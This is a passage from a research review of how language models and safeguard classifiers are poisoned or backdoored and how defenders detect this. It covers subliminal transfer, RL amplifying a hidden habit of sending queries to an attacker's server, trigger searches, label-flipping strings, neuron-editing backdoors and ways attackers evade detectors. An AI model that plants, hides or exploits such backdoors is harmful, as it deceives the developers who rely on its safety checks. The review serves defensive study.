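The researchers tested 11 ways of cleaning the data before training. One was a control that deleted a random 10% of the examples. In the table, the success rate is the share of questions on which GPT-4.1 Mini named the target, averaged over four targets:

| What the defender did to the training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Deleted 10% at random (the control) | 60% |
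| Removed unusual words, compared with ordinary Alpaca answers | 63% |
| Removed unusual words, compared with a clean version of the same data | 61% |
| Had an LLM find suspicious themes and remove matching examples | 54% |
| Told the LLM the target and the method, then had it remove examples | 50% |
| Had another LLM paraphrase every answer | 33% |
| Activation clustering | 50% |
| Spectral signatures | 63% |
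| SPECTRE | 58% |
| Isolation forest | 57% |
| Trained a classifier on real examples of the poison | 32% |

Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest all turn each example into a list of numbers and look for unusual groups or outliers, but they did little or nothing against this attack. The word-count filters caught only 4% to 5% of the poisoned examples. The LLM judge caught at most 1.2% without inside knowledge and 5.8% with it. The same kinds of filter had caught every example of several older attacks.

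Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from the informed judge and from paraphrasing as marginal. This seems fair for the judge, but paraphrasing nearly halved the average success rate on GPT-4.1 Mini and cut it from 57% to 39% on GPT-4.1. Paraphrasing was also unreliable, because the success rate for the United Kingdom on GPT-4.1 Mini rose from 36% to 52%.

The main test was especially hard for filters because every example in the dataset was poisoned, so deleting some left a smaller dataset that was still entirely poisoned. The attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number, which is the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found. For example, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. A developer could realistically end up with an entirely poisoned dataset by getting all their synthetic data from one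 compromised generator.

The attack can also plant a backdoor. When the researchers hid one preference in the prompts and another in the answers, the student showed the second preference mainly when a prompt mentioned the subject of the first.

### Would a classifier pick up the trait?

Both subliminal learning and Phantom Transfer train a student model to copy a teacher's text token by token. A safeguard classifier trained on synthetic data usually reads the generated request and learns to predict one label instead. Because it doesn't learn to imitate the generator's wording, a hidden preference should have much less opportunity to pass into its weights, but no one has tested this.

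The risk is greater if the generator also supplies the labels, because the classifier would then be trained to reproduce any bias in them. It may also be greater for classifiers that explain their decisions. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes language models that give a short rationale or quote evidence along with each label. Training such a model on a generator's rationales would be closer to what Draganov and colleagues did. If the generator were biased in favour of some company, the classifier might become slightly more lenient towards requests that mention it.

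A compromised generator could do more damage by simpler means. It could write mislabeled examples or leave out a concept, as the injected instructions did in Rapid Poison, but the attacker would not need to submit any jailbreaks.

### Rewriting the training data

Paraphrasing was one of the two most effective defences against Phantom Transfer. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) studies a more elaborate version, in which an LLM rewrites every example before training to remove harmful content. Halloran and Bhatt's preferred method also gives the LLM several harmless examples on similar subjects, which a search tool retrieves from a trusted collection.

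They tested the method against five older backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. These attacks made a model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger:

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with harmless examples supplied | 30.7% |
| Rewriting without them | 40.2% |
| CleanGen, which filters suspicious tokens as the model writes | 49.0% |
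| CROW, which changes the training method | 68.6% |

Rewriting with examples increased the total time for one experiment from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, while CleanGen increased it to 33.7. In a separate test on a clean dataset, rewriting with examples didn't lower any model's average score on seven general benchmarks. Rewriting also helped against poison without a trigger. After training on data that was 2% malicious, the undefended models complied with 57% to 76% of harmful requests, while the defended ones complied with 26% to 35%.

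An attack success rate of 31% is still far too high for a safeguard. Halloran and Bhatt also give a proof that supplying harmless examples makes a harmless rewrite more likely, but the proof doesn't establish by how much.

The paper doesn't address a problem with using this method on a safeguard classifier's data, which must include harmful examples labelled "unsafe". If the rewriter turns a harmful request into a harmless one and the label stays the same, the developer has mislabelled their own data, much as the attackers did in Rapid Poison. A developer would need a rewriter that changes the wording but keeps the meaning, and would have to check the labels afterwards. They would also have to trust the rewriter, which in these experiments was a community-made model with its refusals removed.

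### When later training strengthens a backdoor

Further training on clean data can strengthen an inherited backdoor, as Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) showed in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The researchers first gave Qwen3 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 a weak tendency to send the user's question to an attacker's server. Before reinforcement learning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time.

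The training data and the scoring were both clean, but the server returned correct answers, so using it earned a reward. Suppose a model tries a question four times, and only the attempt that uses the server is right. That attempt scores 1 and the others score 0, for an average of 0.25. The training method compares each attempt with the average, so it makes using the server more likely (+0.75) and the other attempts less likely (−0.25 each).

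The rate rose to between 40% and 98% on the training questions and to between 13% and 30% on new ones. For Qwen, it stayed at zero for the first 144 training steps and was close to 100% by step 300. A version with a trigger also grew stronger. Llama Guard 3 checked 409 of the Claude model's responses and flagged none of those that used the server, because it checks for harmful content, not unusual tool use.

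When the researchers planted the habit with less poison, the same training failed to amplify it. The training also amplifies only behaviour that earns a reward. A safeguard classifier trained by reinforcement learning is normally rewarded for correct labels, so a backdoor that mislabels harmful requests should earn no extra reward, and would lose reward if the trigger appeared in correctly labelled data. The danger for a classifier is greater if the reward comes from another model with the same flaw. For general LLMs, including those used as generators, the result means that a clean test before reinforcement learning doesn't show that the finished model is safe.

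### Why clean data doesn't always dilute poison

A developer who distrusts one data source might mix in data from others. Draganov and colleagues found that this weakens their attack, while Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made little difference. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where clean data makes the poison work.

In one experiment, a teacher model told to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, all for a user with the same first name. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users to the training data, the student responded in German to 72% of prompts that contained the name, and to none that didn't.

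The poisoned lists don't show whether German goes with the name or with the task of listing numbers, because the two always appear together. The clean lists have the task without the name, so they leave the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple statistical model, in which L is the share of the trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

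Here *n_p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n_c* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The model starts training as if it had already seen *a* examples of the task alone and *c* examples of the trigger alone, none of them showing the trait. The researchers chose *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated (*q* = 0), *L* stays at 0.03.

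The researchers also tested a small handwritten-digit classifier, which is closer to a safeguard classifier. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". When the patch appeared on other digits, the classifier labelled only 9.8% of them "7". After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

Safeguard datasets often contain this kind of contrast, such as HaloGuard's matched pairs of harmful and harmless examples. These pairs reduce ordinary errors, but they might also help a classifier isolate a trigger. The experiments used small models and artificial poison, so dropping the pairs for that reason would be a mistake. But a large clean dataset may not cancel the effect of a small poisoned one.

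### What a developer can do

The first step is to choose the base model and the generator as carefully as any other supplier, and to record both. For each synthetic example, the record should include the model that wrote it, the model's version and the instructions it was given. If someone later finds that a generator was poisoned, the developer can then remove its examples and retrain instead of discarding everything. A reputable publisher makes deliberate poisoning less likely, but it may not know what its model learned from the web.

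Using a generator from a different family than the base model also makes sense. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this greatly weakens subliminal transfer, although Phantom Transfer shows that it doesn't always prevent it.

Mixing several generators limits how much any one of them can contribute. But if one model writes all the harmless examples and another writes all the harmful ones, the classifier may learn to recognise which model wrote an example instead of whether it is harmful. Each generator should therefore produce both harmless and harmful examples on every topic. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing tags and templates that identify a source before mixing the data, though they haven't tested this.

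Finally, the developer can test the finished classifier for behaviour that the policy and the training data don't explain. They can take a few hundred harmful requests, change only a detail that should be irrelevant, such as a company's name or the format, and look for large changes in score. They can also train a second classifier from an unrelated base model on the same data and read the requests on which the two disagree. This comparison could expose a flaw in one base model but not poison in the shared data, so it also helps to train a third classifier on examples from a different generator. These tests work only if some input comes close to the trigger, so researchers have also developed ways to search a model for triggers directly.

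## Testing a finished classifier for a hidden trigger

A developer who suspects that a finished classifier has a hidden trigger usually has its weights and little else. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how much a defender can find out with such limited access. They built about 800 backdoored models, some of them safety classifiers, from six LLMs with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

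The defender in these tests can read the weights and run the model, and knows what misbehaviour to look for, such as harmful requests labelled "safe". They don't have the training data, a trusted clean version of the model or any hint about the trigger, and they don't know whether the model has a backdoor.

### How the researchers built the backdoored classifiers

Hughes and colleagues started from general LLMs, not from products like Llama Guard. They instructed each model to classify a message and answer with one word, then fine-tuned it on three kinds of example:

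- harmful requests, labelled "unsafe"
- the same kind of harmful requests with the trigger added, labelled "safe"
- ordinary harmless instructions, labelled "safe"

In most models, the examples with the trigger made up 10% of the training set. This table shows how often the most effective backdoor on each base model worked:

| Base model | Harmful requests labelled "safe" without the trigger | Harmful requests labelled "safe" with the trigger |
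|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1% | 100% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 14% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 96% |

The attack succeeded on most of the models, and size doesn't explain the exceptions. Llama 3.1 8B hardly learned this backdoor, but it was the easiest model to teach a different backdoor that made it answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. The researchers don't explain why. The figure for Gemma is uncertain because the paper gives at least 83% elsewhere.

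### Trying many strings, or improving one

One way to search for a trigger is to try many candidates. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from each model's vocabulary, added each one to about 150 test prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the misbehaviour. Running the same search on a classifier takes about 3.6 million classifications.

The other way is to start with an arbitrary string and improve it. The model's gradients estimate how small changes to the input would affect the output. At each step, the program uses them to choose promising replacements for tokens in the string, tries a batch of these replacements, and keeps the best. Hughes and colleagues ran this for up to 300 steps on a string of five tokens.

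Across all four kinds of misbehaviour in the study, the list search ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. The gradient search never found the trigger, but it did find strings that worked as general jailbreaks.

This is probably because many strings can make an LLM produce the target output, and the gradient search accepts any of them. The search also relies on partial successes. It can often improve a jailbreak one token at a time, but a trigger that works only when complete gives little sign that the search is getting close.

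However, the comparison is weaker evidence about safety classifiers than about chatbots, because the basic gradient search looked for strings that would make a model begin its answer with a phrase of agreement, which a classifier never writes. A search for strings that make the classifier output "safe" would be a fairer test, although it might find accidental weaknesses before it found the trigger.

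### The planted trigger was always on the list

The list search had a large advantage because the researchers always added the planted trigger to the random tokens and put each candidate where the trigger had appeared during training. The experiment therefore measures whether a trigger stands out once someone tries it, but not whether a defender would try it.

One Qwen model has a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would contain a single-token trigger about one time in six. Testing the whole vocabulary on 150 prompts would take about 23 million classifications, which is feasible for a small classifier. But there are about 23 billion possible pairs of tokens, and testing them all the same way would take more than 3 trillion. Searching for longer phrases is infeasible unless part of the phrase acts as a trigger alone, as it did in Lelle's adapters.

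Some backdoors are triggered by a concept instead of a fixed string. In one of the *ToxScreen* attacks, any discussion of a particular person activates the backdoor, which the researchers call invisible to a search over tokens. Another attack used several ways of referring to one US politician as triggers, but the names of two other politicians also activated the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. A tester might therefore find the concept by trying related words, but wouldn't learn exactly which words the attacker used.

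Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner looks for candidate triggers in text generated by the suspect model. LLMs memorise some of their training text, so when the model writes freely, its output may include poisoned training examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that trigger a fixed output and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models.

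Triggers based on a topic or tone leak less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 free generations was about Harry Potter, and that one wouldn't have activated the backdoor. A safeguard classifier might leak even less if its developer trained it to predict labels and not to reproduce the requests.

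### When other strings work as well as the trigger

Hughes and colleagues write that the list search recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. In their tests on safety classifiers, the trigger stood out clearly in those built on Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, and the clean counterparts had no comparable token. There was little to find in the classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B because it had barely learned the backdoor.

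On the Qwen3 4B classifier, 97% of the random candidates also flipped the label from "unsafe" to "safe". The planted trigger ranked first, but this did not help identify it because nearly every other token worked too. The training data may be the cause. Every harmful example with the single-token trigger was labelled "safe" and every one without it was labelled "unsafe", so the model could fit the labels by reacting to any stray token.

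On the OLMo classifier, the planted trigger ranked 23rd. A defender who didn't already know the trigger would have had 22 stronger candidates to consider first and no reason to single out the 23rd.

Either result should still stop a developer from using the classifier. If adding a random token makes a harmful request pass, the classifier is unsafe whether or not someone poisoned it. Hughes and colleagues similarly argue that a model with so many weaknesses is itself suspicious. But neither result identifies the attacker's trigger or proves that there was an attacker.

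Classifiers with no known poisoning have the same weakness. In *EchoGram* (Schulz and Yeung, 2025), researchers at HiddenLayer found short, often meaningless strings that make a classifier label an attack as harmless. One string defeated an older version of HiddenLayer's own prompt-injection detector. The researchers collected candidate strings, added each to 100 prompts and counted how many labels changed, much like the list search in *ToxScreen*.

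Schulz and Yeung blame unbalanced training data. Developers often take their harmless examples from some public datasets and their attacks from others, and label each dataset as a whole. The classifier then learns to treat a phrase as evidence of safety if it is common in a harmless dataset and missing from the attacks. This is an accidental version of the Omission Attack, in which Huang and colleagues deliberately removed a concept from the "unsafe" examples.

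On the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's safeguard classifier, single tokens changed the labels of only some prompts, but a pair of tokens changed the labels of many more. The same pair also worked on a version with 4 billion parameters. The method can also produce false positives by building harmless sentences from words that the classifier associates with attacks.

Schulz and Yeung show examples but give no success rates, and they sell protection against such attacks. Their suggestion that the defences of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini share the weakness goes beyond their evidence, which comes from other classifiers. Still, a few working examples are enough to show that a string nobody planted can flip a classifier's labels.

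A developer who finds such a string should first look for it in the training data. If it appears in harmful texts labelled "safe", someone may have poisoned the data. If it is just common in one harmless dataset, adding correctly labelled attacks that contain it to the training data should weaken the effect. Someone who downloaded the classifier can't make this check and has to look for evidence in the model.

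### What the curvature test adds

Hughes and colleagues developed a second test to separate planted triggers from ordinary jailbreaks. It starts from a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a behaviour, such as refusing a request. As in the *Rapid Poison* experiments, the strength of the behaviour, B, is how far an input's activations lie in that direction. The test then measures how closely the input and the weights interact in producing B. Mathematically, it takes the mixed second derivative of B, which describes how a small change in the input alters B's sensitivity to the weights. This is why the researchers call it a curvature analysis. The largest singular value of that matrix, σ₁, gives the strength of the interaction in its strongest direction. The score for a candidate string *c* compares σ₁ with and without the string:

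ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

If adding a string lowers σ₁ from 50 to 10, ρ is 0.2. The researchers think a planted trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism, which makes B much less sensitive to the weights. Most of the jailbreak strings they found overcame the refusal without lowering σ₁ as much.

The researchers kept only candidates that succeeded at least 30% of the time and had a ρ of 0.80 or less. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers, although the paper gives no exact counts. The paper gives the ρ cut-off as 0.70 elsewhere, so a developer couldn't simply copy it.

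The test helps to sort candidates already found, which the success rate alone can't do. But the researchers define B only for refusing requests, sentiment and attitudes to a particular person, not for safety labels. The direction from "safe" to "unsafe" that Huang and colleagues measured in Llama Guard 4 might work, but nobody appears to have tried it.

### Reading an adapter's weights

Lelle tried to detect poisoned adapters from their weights alone, using a single statistic, but the method failed on a larger model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reached 100% accuracy by combining 20 statistics.

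Their method relies on singular values. Any matrix of weight changes can be split into separate directions, each with a singular value that gives its strength. The researchers expected a simple rule such as "if this word appears, give that answer" to concentrate the change in one direction. The share of the strongest direction measures this:

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

An adapter with strengths of 8, 1 and 1 has an E of 0.8, while one with strengths of 4, 3 and 3 has an E of 0.4. The researchers calculated E and four other statistics for each of four attention matrices, the parts of a layer that combine information from different tokens. The other statistics were the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, how evenly the strengths were spread, and whether a few weights had changed far more than the rest. A simple classifier used the resulting 20 numbers to estimate the probability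 that the adapter was poisoned.

For each base model, the training set for this classifier had 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, and the test set had another 50 of each. Combining the statistics mattered because no single type was best on all three base models.

Several features of the test made it easier than screening a public hub:

- The adapters changed only one layer of the model, whereas Lelle's changed all 28. A backdoor spread over many layers could leave a fainter mark in each.
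- The poisoned adapters used only two triggers, a rare token and a short phrase.
- None of the clean adapters in the test set was a classifier, so the results don't show how often the method would wrongly flag one.
- With no errors on 50 clean adapters, the true false positive rate for a base model could still be as high as about 6%. Even a rate of 1% would produce 100 false alarms among 10,000 clean adapters.

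The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, concluded that weight analysis works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison, and performs much worse on large, complex models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, quotes that conclusion and describes a method that also identifies part of the trigger in small models.

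### Finding the trigger in the weights

Khilar's method needs the original base model and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of it, but no poisoned ones. The clean versions don't have to be trained for the same task. Let ΔW be the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a clean version, and let x_k be the numbers that represent token *k* when it reaches a given layer. The method calculates how strongly the changed weights react to each token:

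score(k) = ‖ΔW · x_k‖

These scores are almost useless by themselves, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to raise the scores of the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each token with its usual score, using the average and standard deviation from pairs of clean models:

z(k) = (score(k) − average) / standard deviation

Suppose one token scores 30, and its scores in clean models average 29 with a standard deviation of 2, so its z is 0.5. Another token scores 12, and its scores in clean models average 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z is 4 and it is far more suspicious. The method calculates z in several early layers and reports the token with the highest value.

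On two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar had also trained these models on decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but had no effect, so a method that only detected unusual opening phrases would have failed. The preparation took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and a tester can reuse it for every suspect model built on the same base model.

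Attackers who know the method can easily defeat it. Khilar trained backdoored models with a penalty on the trigger's score in the layers that the method reads. The method failed on both triggers tested, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change. In another test, the attacker left the early layers out of the training and then added random changes of a normal size to them. The method failed on all eight of those models, and the backdoors still worked.

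The main results come from models with fewer than half a billion parameters that had learned to agree with a user's wrong answers. None of them was a safety classifier. The method would suit a developer who receives a fine-tuned classifier and knows its base model, but it can't show that a classifier is free of hidden triggers if it came from an attacker who has read the paper.

### Rejecting suspicious inputs at run time

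A developer may also use an adapter without knowing whether it is clean, and watch for inputs that seem to activate a backdoor. *LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) describes a system that does this by monitoring the output of the adapter's matrix A, which compresses the model's activations to a few numbers at each place where the adapter is attached.

They found that a trigger usually causes a sharp spike at a few tokens. For each place, LoRAScan takes the largest activation M and the average activation a over all tokens in the prompt, and calculates:

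s = M · log(1 + M/a)

If the largest activation is 2 and the average is 1, s is about 2.2. If the largest rises to 4 and the average stays at 1, s is about 6.4. The score rises most when a strong reaction is concentrated in a small part of the prompt.

Before deployment, LoRAScan runs 40 ordinary prompts and selects the 5% of places where s varies least, because an unusual value is easiest to see there. It puts the scores from those places on a common scale, averages them and rejects any prompt whose average is too high. Without this selection, it caught fewer of the prompts with triggers, 81% when monitoring every place and 55% when monitoring a random 5%.

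With the selected places, LoRAScan rejected 98.5% of the prompts with triggers and let 96.6% of the clean ones through. The test covered 75 backdoored adapters on five LLMs with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Setup took about 12 seconds per adapter, and each prompt took about 30 milliseconds to check on powerful graphics processors. ONION, an older method that looks for odd words, took 14 milliseconds per prompt but caught only 72% of those with triggers.

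The false positive rate of 3.4% is a serious problem for a safeguard. At that rate, a product with 999,000 harmless requests a day would wrongly reject about 34,000 of them, nearly seven times as many as in the earlier example of an over-blocking attack. Obidov and Guo set the threshold so that only about 0.1% of clean prompts would exceed it if the scores were normally distributed. The actual rate was more than 30 times higher, so the 40 prompts probably didn't represent the variety in the test. A developer could calibrate LoRAScan on more of the product's own traffic, and send flagged requests to a second classifier instead of blocking them.

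The 75 adapters made chatbots answer harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or write negative remarks, and none was a safeguard classifier. LoRAScan also needs access to the adapter's activations, so it doesn't work for a customer who can only send requests to someone else's service. Obidov and Guo acknowledge that an attacker could train an adapter to avoid spikes, as Khilar's attacker avoided high scores.

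Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector needs 500 labelled adapters for each base model, but then screens each file only once and adds no delay to the product. LoRAScan needs only 40 prompts to set up but delays every request. The developer loses a whole adapter to a false alarm from the first detector, but only a single request to one from LoRAScan.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

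Each detector so far has failed against some attackers, and a better detector may not always be possible. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors would defeat every efficient detector, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Their two main results cover testers with different levels of access to the model.

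One result shows how an attacker can hide a trigger from testers who can only send inputs and read the outputs. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the public key can verify. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the classifier gives the label the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original classifier.

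This kind of backdoor can be planted in any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. A tester without the secret key can't feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, and seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help them make new ones. More test prompts therefore can't rule out such a backdoor.

Someone who examines the model itself might notice the extra components, which the attacker in this proof doesn't try to hide. In a text classifier, a signature would probably look like a long string of random characters. A filter for meaningless text could also catch it, unless the attacker found a way to encode it in ordinary words.

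The other result covers testers who have the full weights and the training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the starting numbers that are supposed to be random. No efficient test can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. A similar proof for another type of network assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern in random data.

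Both proofs about full access apply to networks with one hidden layer, whose first layer of weights stays random. A safeguard classifier has many layers, and its developer adjusts the weights throughout training. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor would survive that training. Their conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible therefore holds only in the sense that no method can detect every possible backdoor. Many real ones may still be detectable.

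An auditor therefore can't certify a classifier from an untrusted publisher on the basis of a clean test result. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the trainer prove that they ran the agreed procedure with random numbers they didn't choose. Such proofs require far more computation than the training, and they don't help a customer who relies on the trainer to design the procedure.

Another proposed defence adds random noise to each input and averages the results, which can neutralise triggers that change the input only slightly. The proof that this works depends on knowing how large that change can be, and on the correct labels varying smoothly between similar inputs. Text rarely meets the second condition, since one word can make a harmless request harmful. Paraphrasing a request before classifying it is a similar defence, but the backdoors in *Rapid Poison* also responded to paraphrases.

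### Why poisoned data is different

An attacker who can only add labelled examples to a training set has less power than one who builds the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this weaker attacker can't plant a trigger rule that is easy for training to install but infeasible for a well-informed defender to work out. The trigger rule decides whether an input counts as a trigger, and it can be as simple as "contains this word" or far more complicated.

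To plant a backdoor's rule, the attacker gives the training procedure examples labelled according to that rule. If the backdoor then works on new inputs, the procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't plant it by supplying examples either.

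Kaneko tested this on four LLMs with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list *x* of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker had a secret list *w* of 16 weights. An input was a trigger if:

(w · x) mod 1,024 ≥ 512

In the easy version, only one weight was nonzero, so the rule depended on a single secret position in the list. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models identified triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The models memorised many of their training examples, but neither side's models did better than chance on new inputs.

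Kaneko also tested three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or patterns of word choice as the trigger. The attacks were designed to be hard to notice, but defenders with labelled examples learned to recognise the triggers with 80% to 88% accuracy, compared with 79% to 90% for the attackers' own models.

The theorem applies only if the defender has the model's weights and as many representative examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker used. The attacker's secret must also influence the model only through the labels, and the training inputs must resemble those on which the backdoor will be used. The Omission Attack probably doesn't meet these conditions, because its attacker edits the texts and every poisoned example gets the same label.

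The result also concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor. The defender in *ToxScreen* has no triggered inputs, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. Kaneko shows that existing search tools can sometimes supply the needed examples. For triggers that required several strings to appear together, candidates from one such tool were good enough to learn rules with up to eight strings. With ten strings, most attempts failed within the experiment's limit of 10,000 examples.

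The two theories are compatible because they describe attackers with different access. Goldwasser and colleagues' results apply to a publisher who controls the whole training process or edits the finished model. Kaneko's theory applies to someone who can only poison the labels, such as a dishonest annotator. An auditor who doesn't know how a classifier was made has to allow for the stronger attacker.

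Kaneko's result is most useful after an incident. If investigators find harmful requests that a poisoned classifier let through, they can train a model to recognise the rule behind them and use it to search earlier traffic for more. But they may need many examples. With only 100 triggers in the easy version of the number test, the defenders' accuracy was between 51% and 59%, barely better than guessing.

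## Altered model files, and what a signature can prove

A test of a finished classifier covers only the files as they were at the time of the test. An attacker who can write to those files later can change the classifier's labels without supplying any training data, or replace the classifier with another model.

A model usually comes as a folder of files, and a change to any part of the package could affect the labels:

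| Part | What it does | What a change could do to a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold the numbers the model learned in training | Make it label requests with a trigger "safe", or make it worse at everything |
| Computation graph | Sets out the operations the model performs, in order | Add a rule that overrides the score for some inputs |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into tokens | Turn dangerous words into harmless tokens before the model reads them |
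| Prompt template | Surrounds each request with fixed text, often including the policy | Remove a hazard category, or cut out part of the request |
| Loading code | Reads the files and starts the model | Return "safe" whatever the model computed |

Researchers have demonstrated attacks on weights, graphs, loading code, model names and memory. None of the attacks described here targeted a safeguard classifier, so their effects on one are inferences from how classifiers work. The table's entries for the tokenizer and the template are also inferences.

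### Editing a handful of neurons

Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft gave AI agents a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons, as they describe in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026). They call the method Lazarus. A neuron here is a small unit in one of the model's feed-forward blocks. It reads the model's internal activations h and calculates:

a(h) = silu(w_gate · h) × (w_up · h), where silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

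The model multiplies a(h) by the neuron's output weights and adds the result to its running calculation. If w_gate · h is −10, silu gives about −0.0005, and the neuron contributes almost nothing. If w_gate · h is 5, silu gives about 4.97, and the neuron can contribute a lot. So the gate weights largely determine when a neuron is active, and the output weights determine which tokens it makes more likely.

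The researchers chose dormant neurons, whose removal hardly changes the model's predictions. They rewrote the weights so that each neuron's activation stayed near zero on ordinary input, but the neuron promoted one token of the attacker's command when the trigger appeared. The attack needs about one neuron for each token in the command.

The attack on NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B used 23 example sessions and edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the model's last block. The model then wrote the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none without it. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B was harder to control. Editing six neurons worked 51% of the time with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. The edited Qwen model still performed much like the original on a mathematics test and a set of terminal tasks.

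Llama Guard's answer is a single word, so changing one or two neurons in a similar way might be enough to make it write "safe". The edited neurons would have to outweigh everything in the model that favours "unsafe", and nobody appears to have tested whether they could.

The attacker needs write access to the weights. Microsoft says a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide it (Pogorelec, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). The company hasn't seen attackers use Lazarus. But Zeng and colleagues mention an older public demonstration in which researchers edited GPT-J-6B, an open model, to state a chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model did as well as the original on standard benchmarks.

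An AI agent built a detector for Lazarus that needs no copy of the original model. In a test, the detector flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones. At these rates, on a hub with 10,000 clean models and 10 edited ones, it would flag about 970 clean models and nine edited ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be false.

Comparing a model with its original works better, because ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few weight vectors. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said in Pogorelec's article that reliable detection requires this comparison and that no scan can prove a model safe. A company can make the comparison easily if it keeps an untouched copy of its classifier where the attacker can't change it.

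### Publishing a poisoned checkpoint

An attacker with the resources for some training can publish an entire poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), much as Lelle's attacker published a poisoned adapter. Microsoft warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of its authors also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which measured such an attack on versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters.

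The researchers fine-tuned each model on examples in which a trigger in a tool's output led to a harmful command. They paired every poisoned example with a clean one that lacked the trigger, so that the model would not misbehave at other times. The paper gives the poisoning rate ρ as a percentage of the original clean data. With the paired examples included, the poisoned share of the whole training set is smaller:

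share = ρ / (1 + 2ρ)

At a stated rate of 50%, the share is 0.5 / (1 + 1) = 25%. The attack success rates below come from tasks in five software projects that the models had not seen in training:

| Stated poisoning rate | Share of the whole training set | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 8.3% or less | 0% |
| 25% | 16.7% | 33–63% |
| 50% | 25% | 84–95% |

The first row covers only one of the three harmful commands. These rates are far higher than the 1% that Huang and colleagues used against Llama Guard 4. They are probably weak evidence about safeguard classifiers, because the agents had to recognise the trigger during a long task and write a working command, while a classifier only has to choose a label.

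Poisoning also made the models worse at coding, which might have warned a buyer. Syros and colleagues corrected this with a short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks. The smaller model scored 31.0% on a benchmark of terminal tasks before the attack, 24.1% after poisoning, and 35.6% after the extra training, so someone choosing between the clean and final poisoned models by that score would pick the poisoned one. The attack success rate rose slightly to 96.2% after the extra training.

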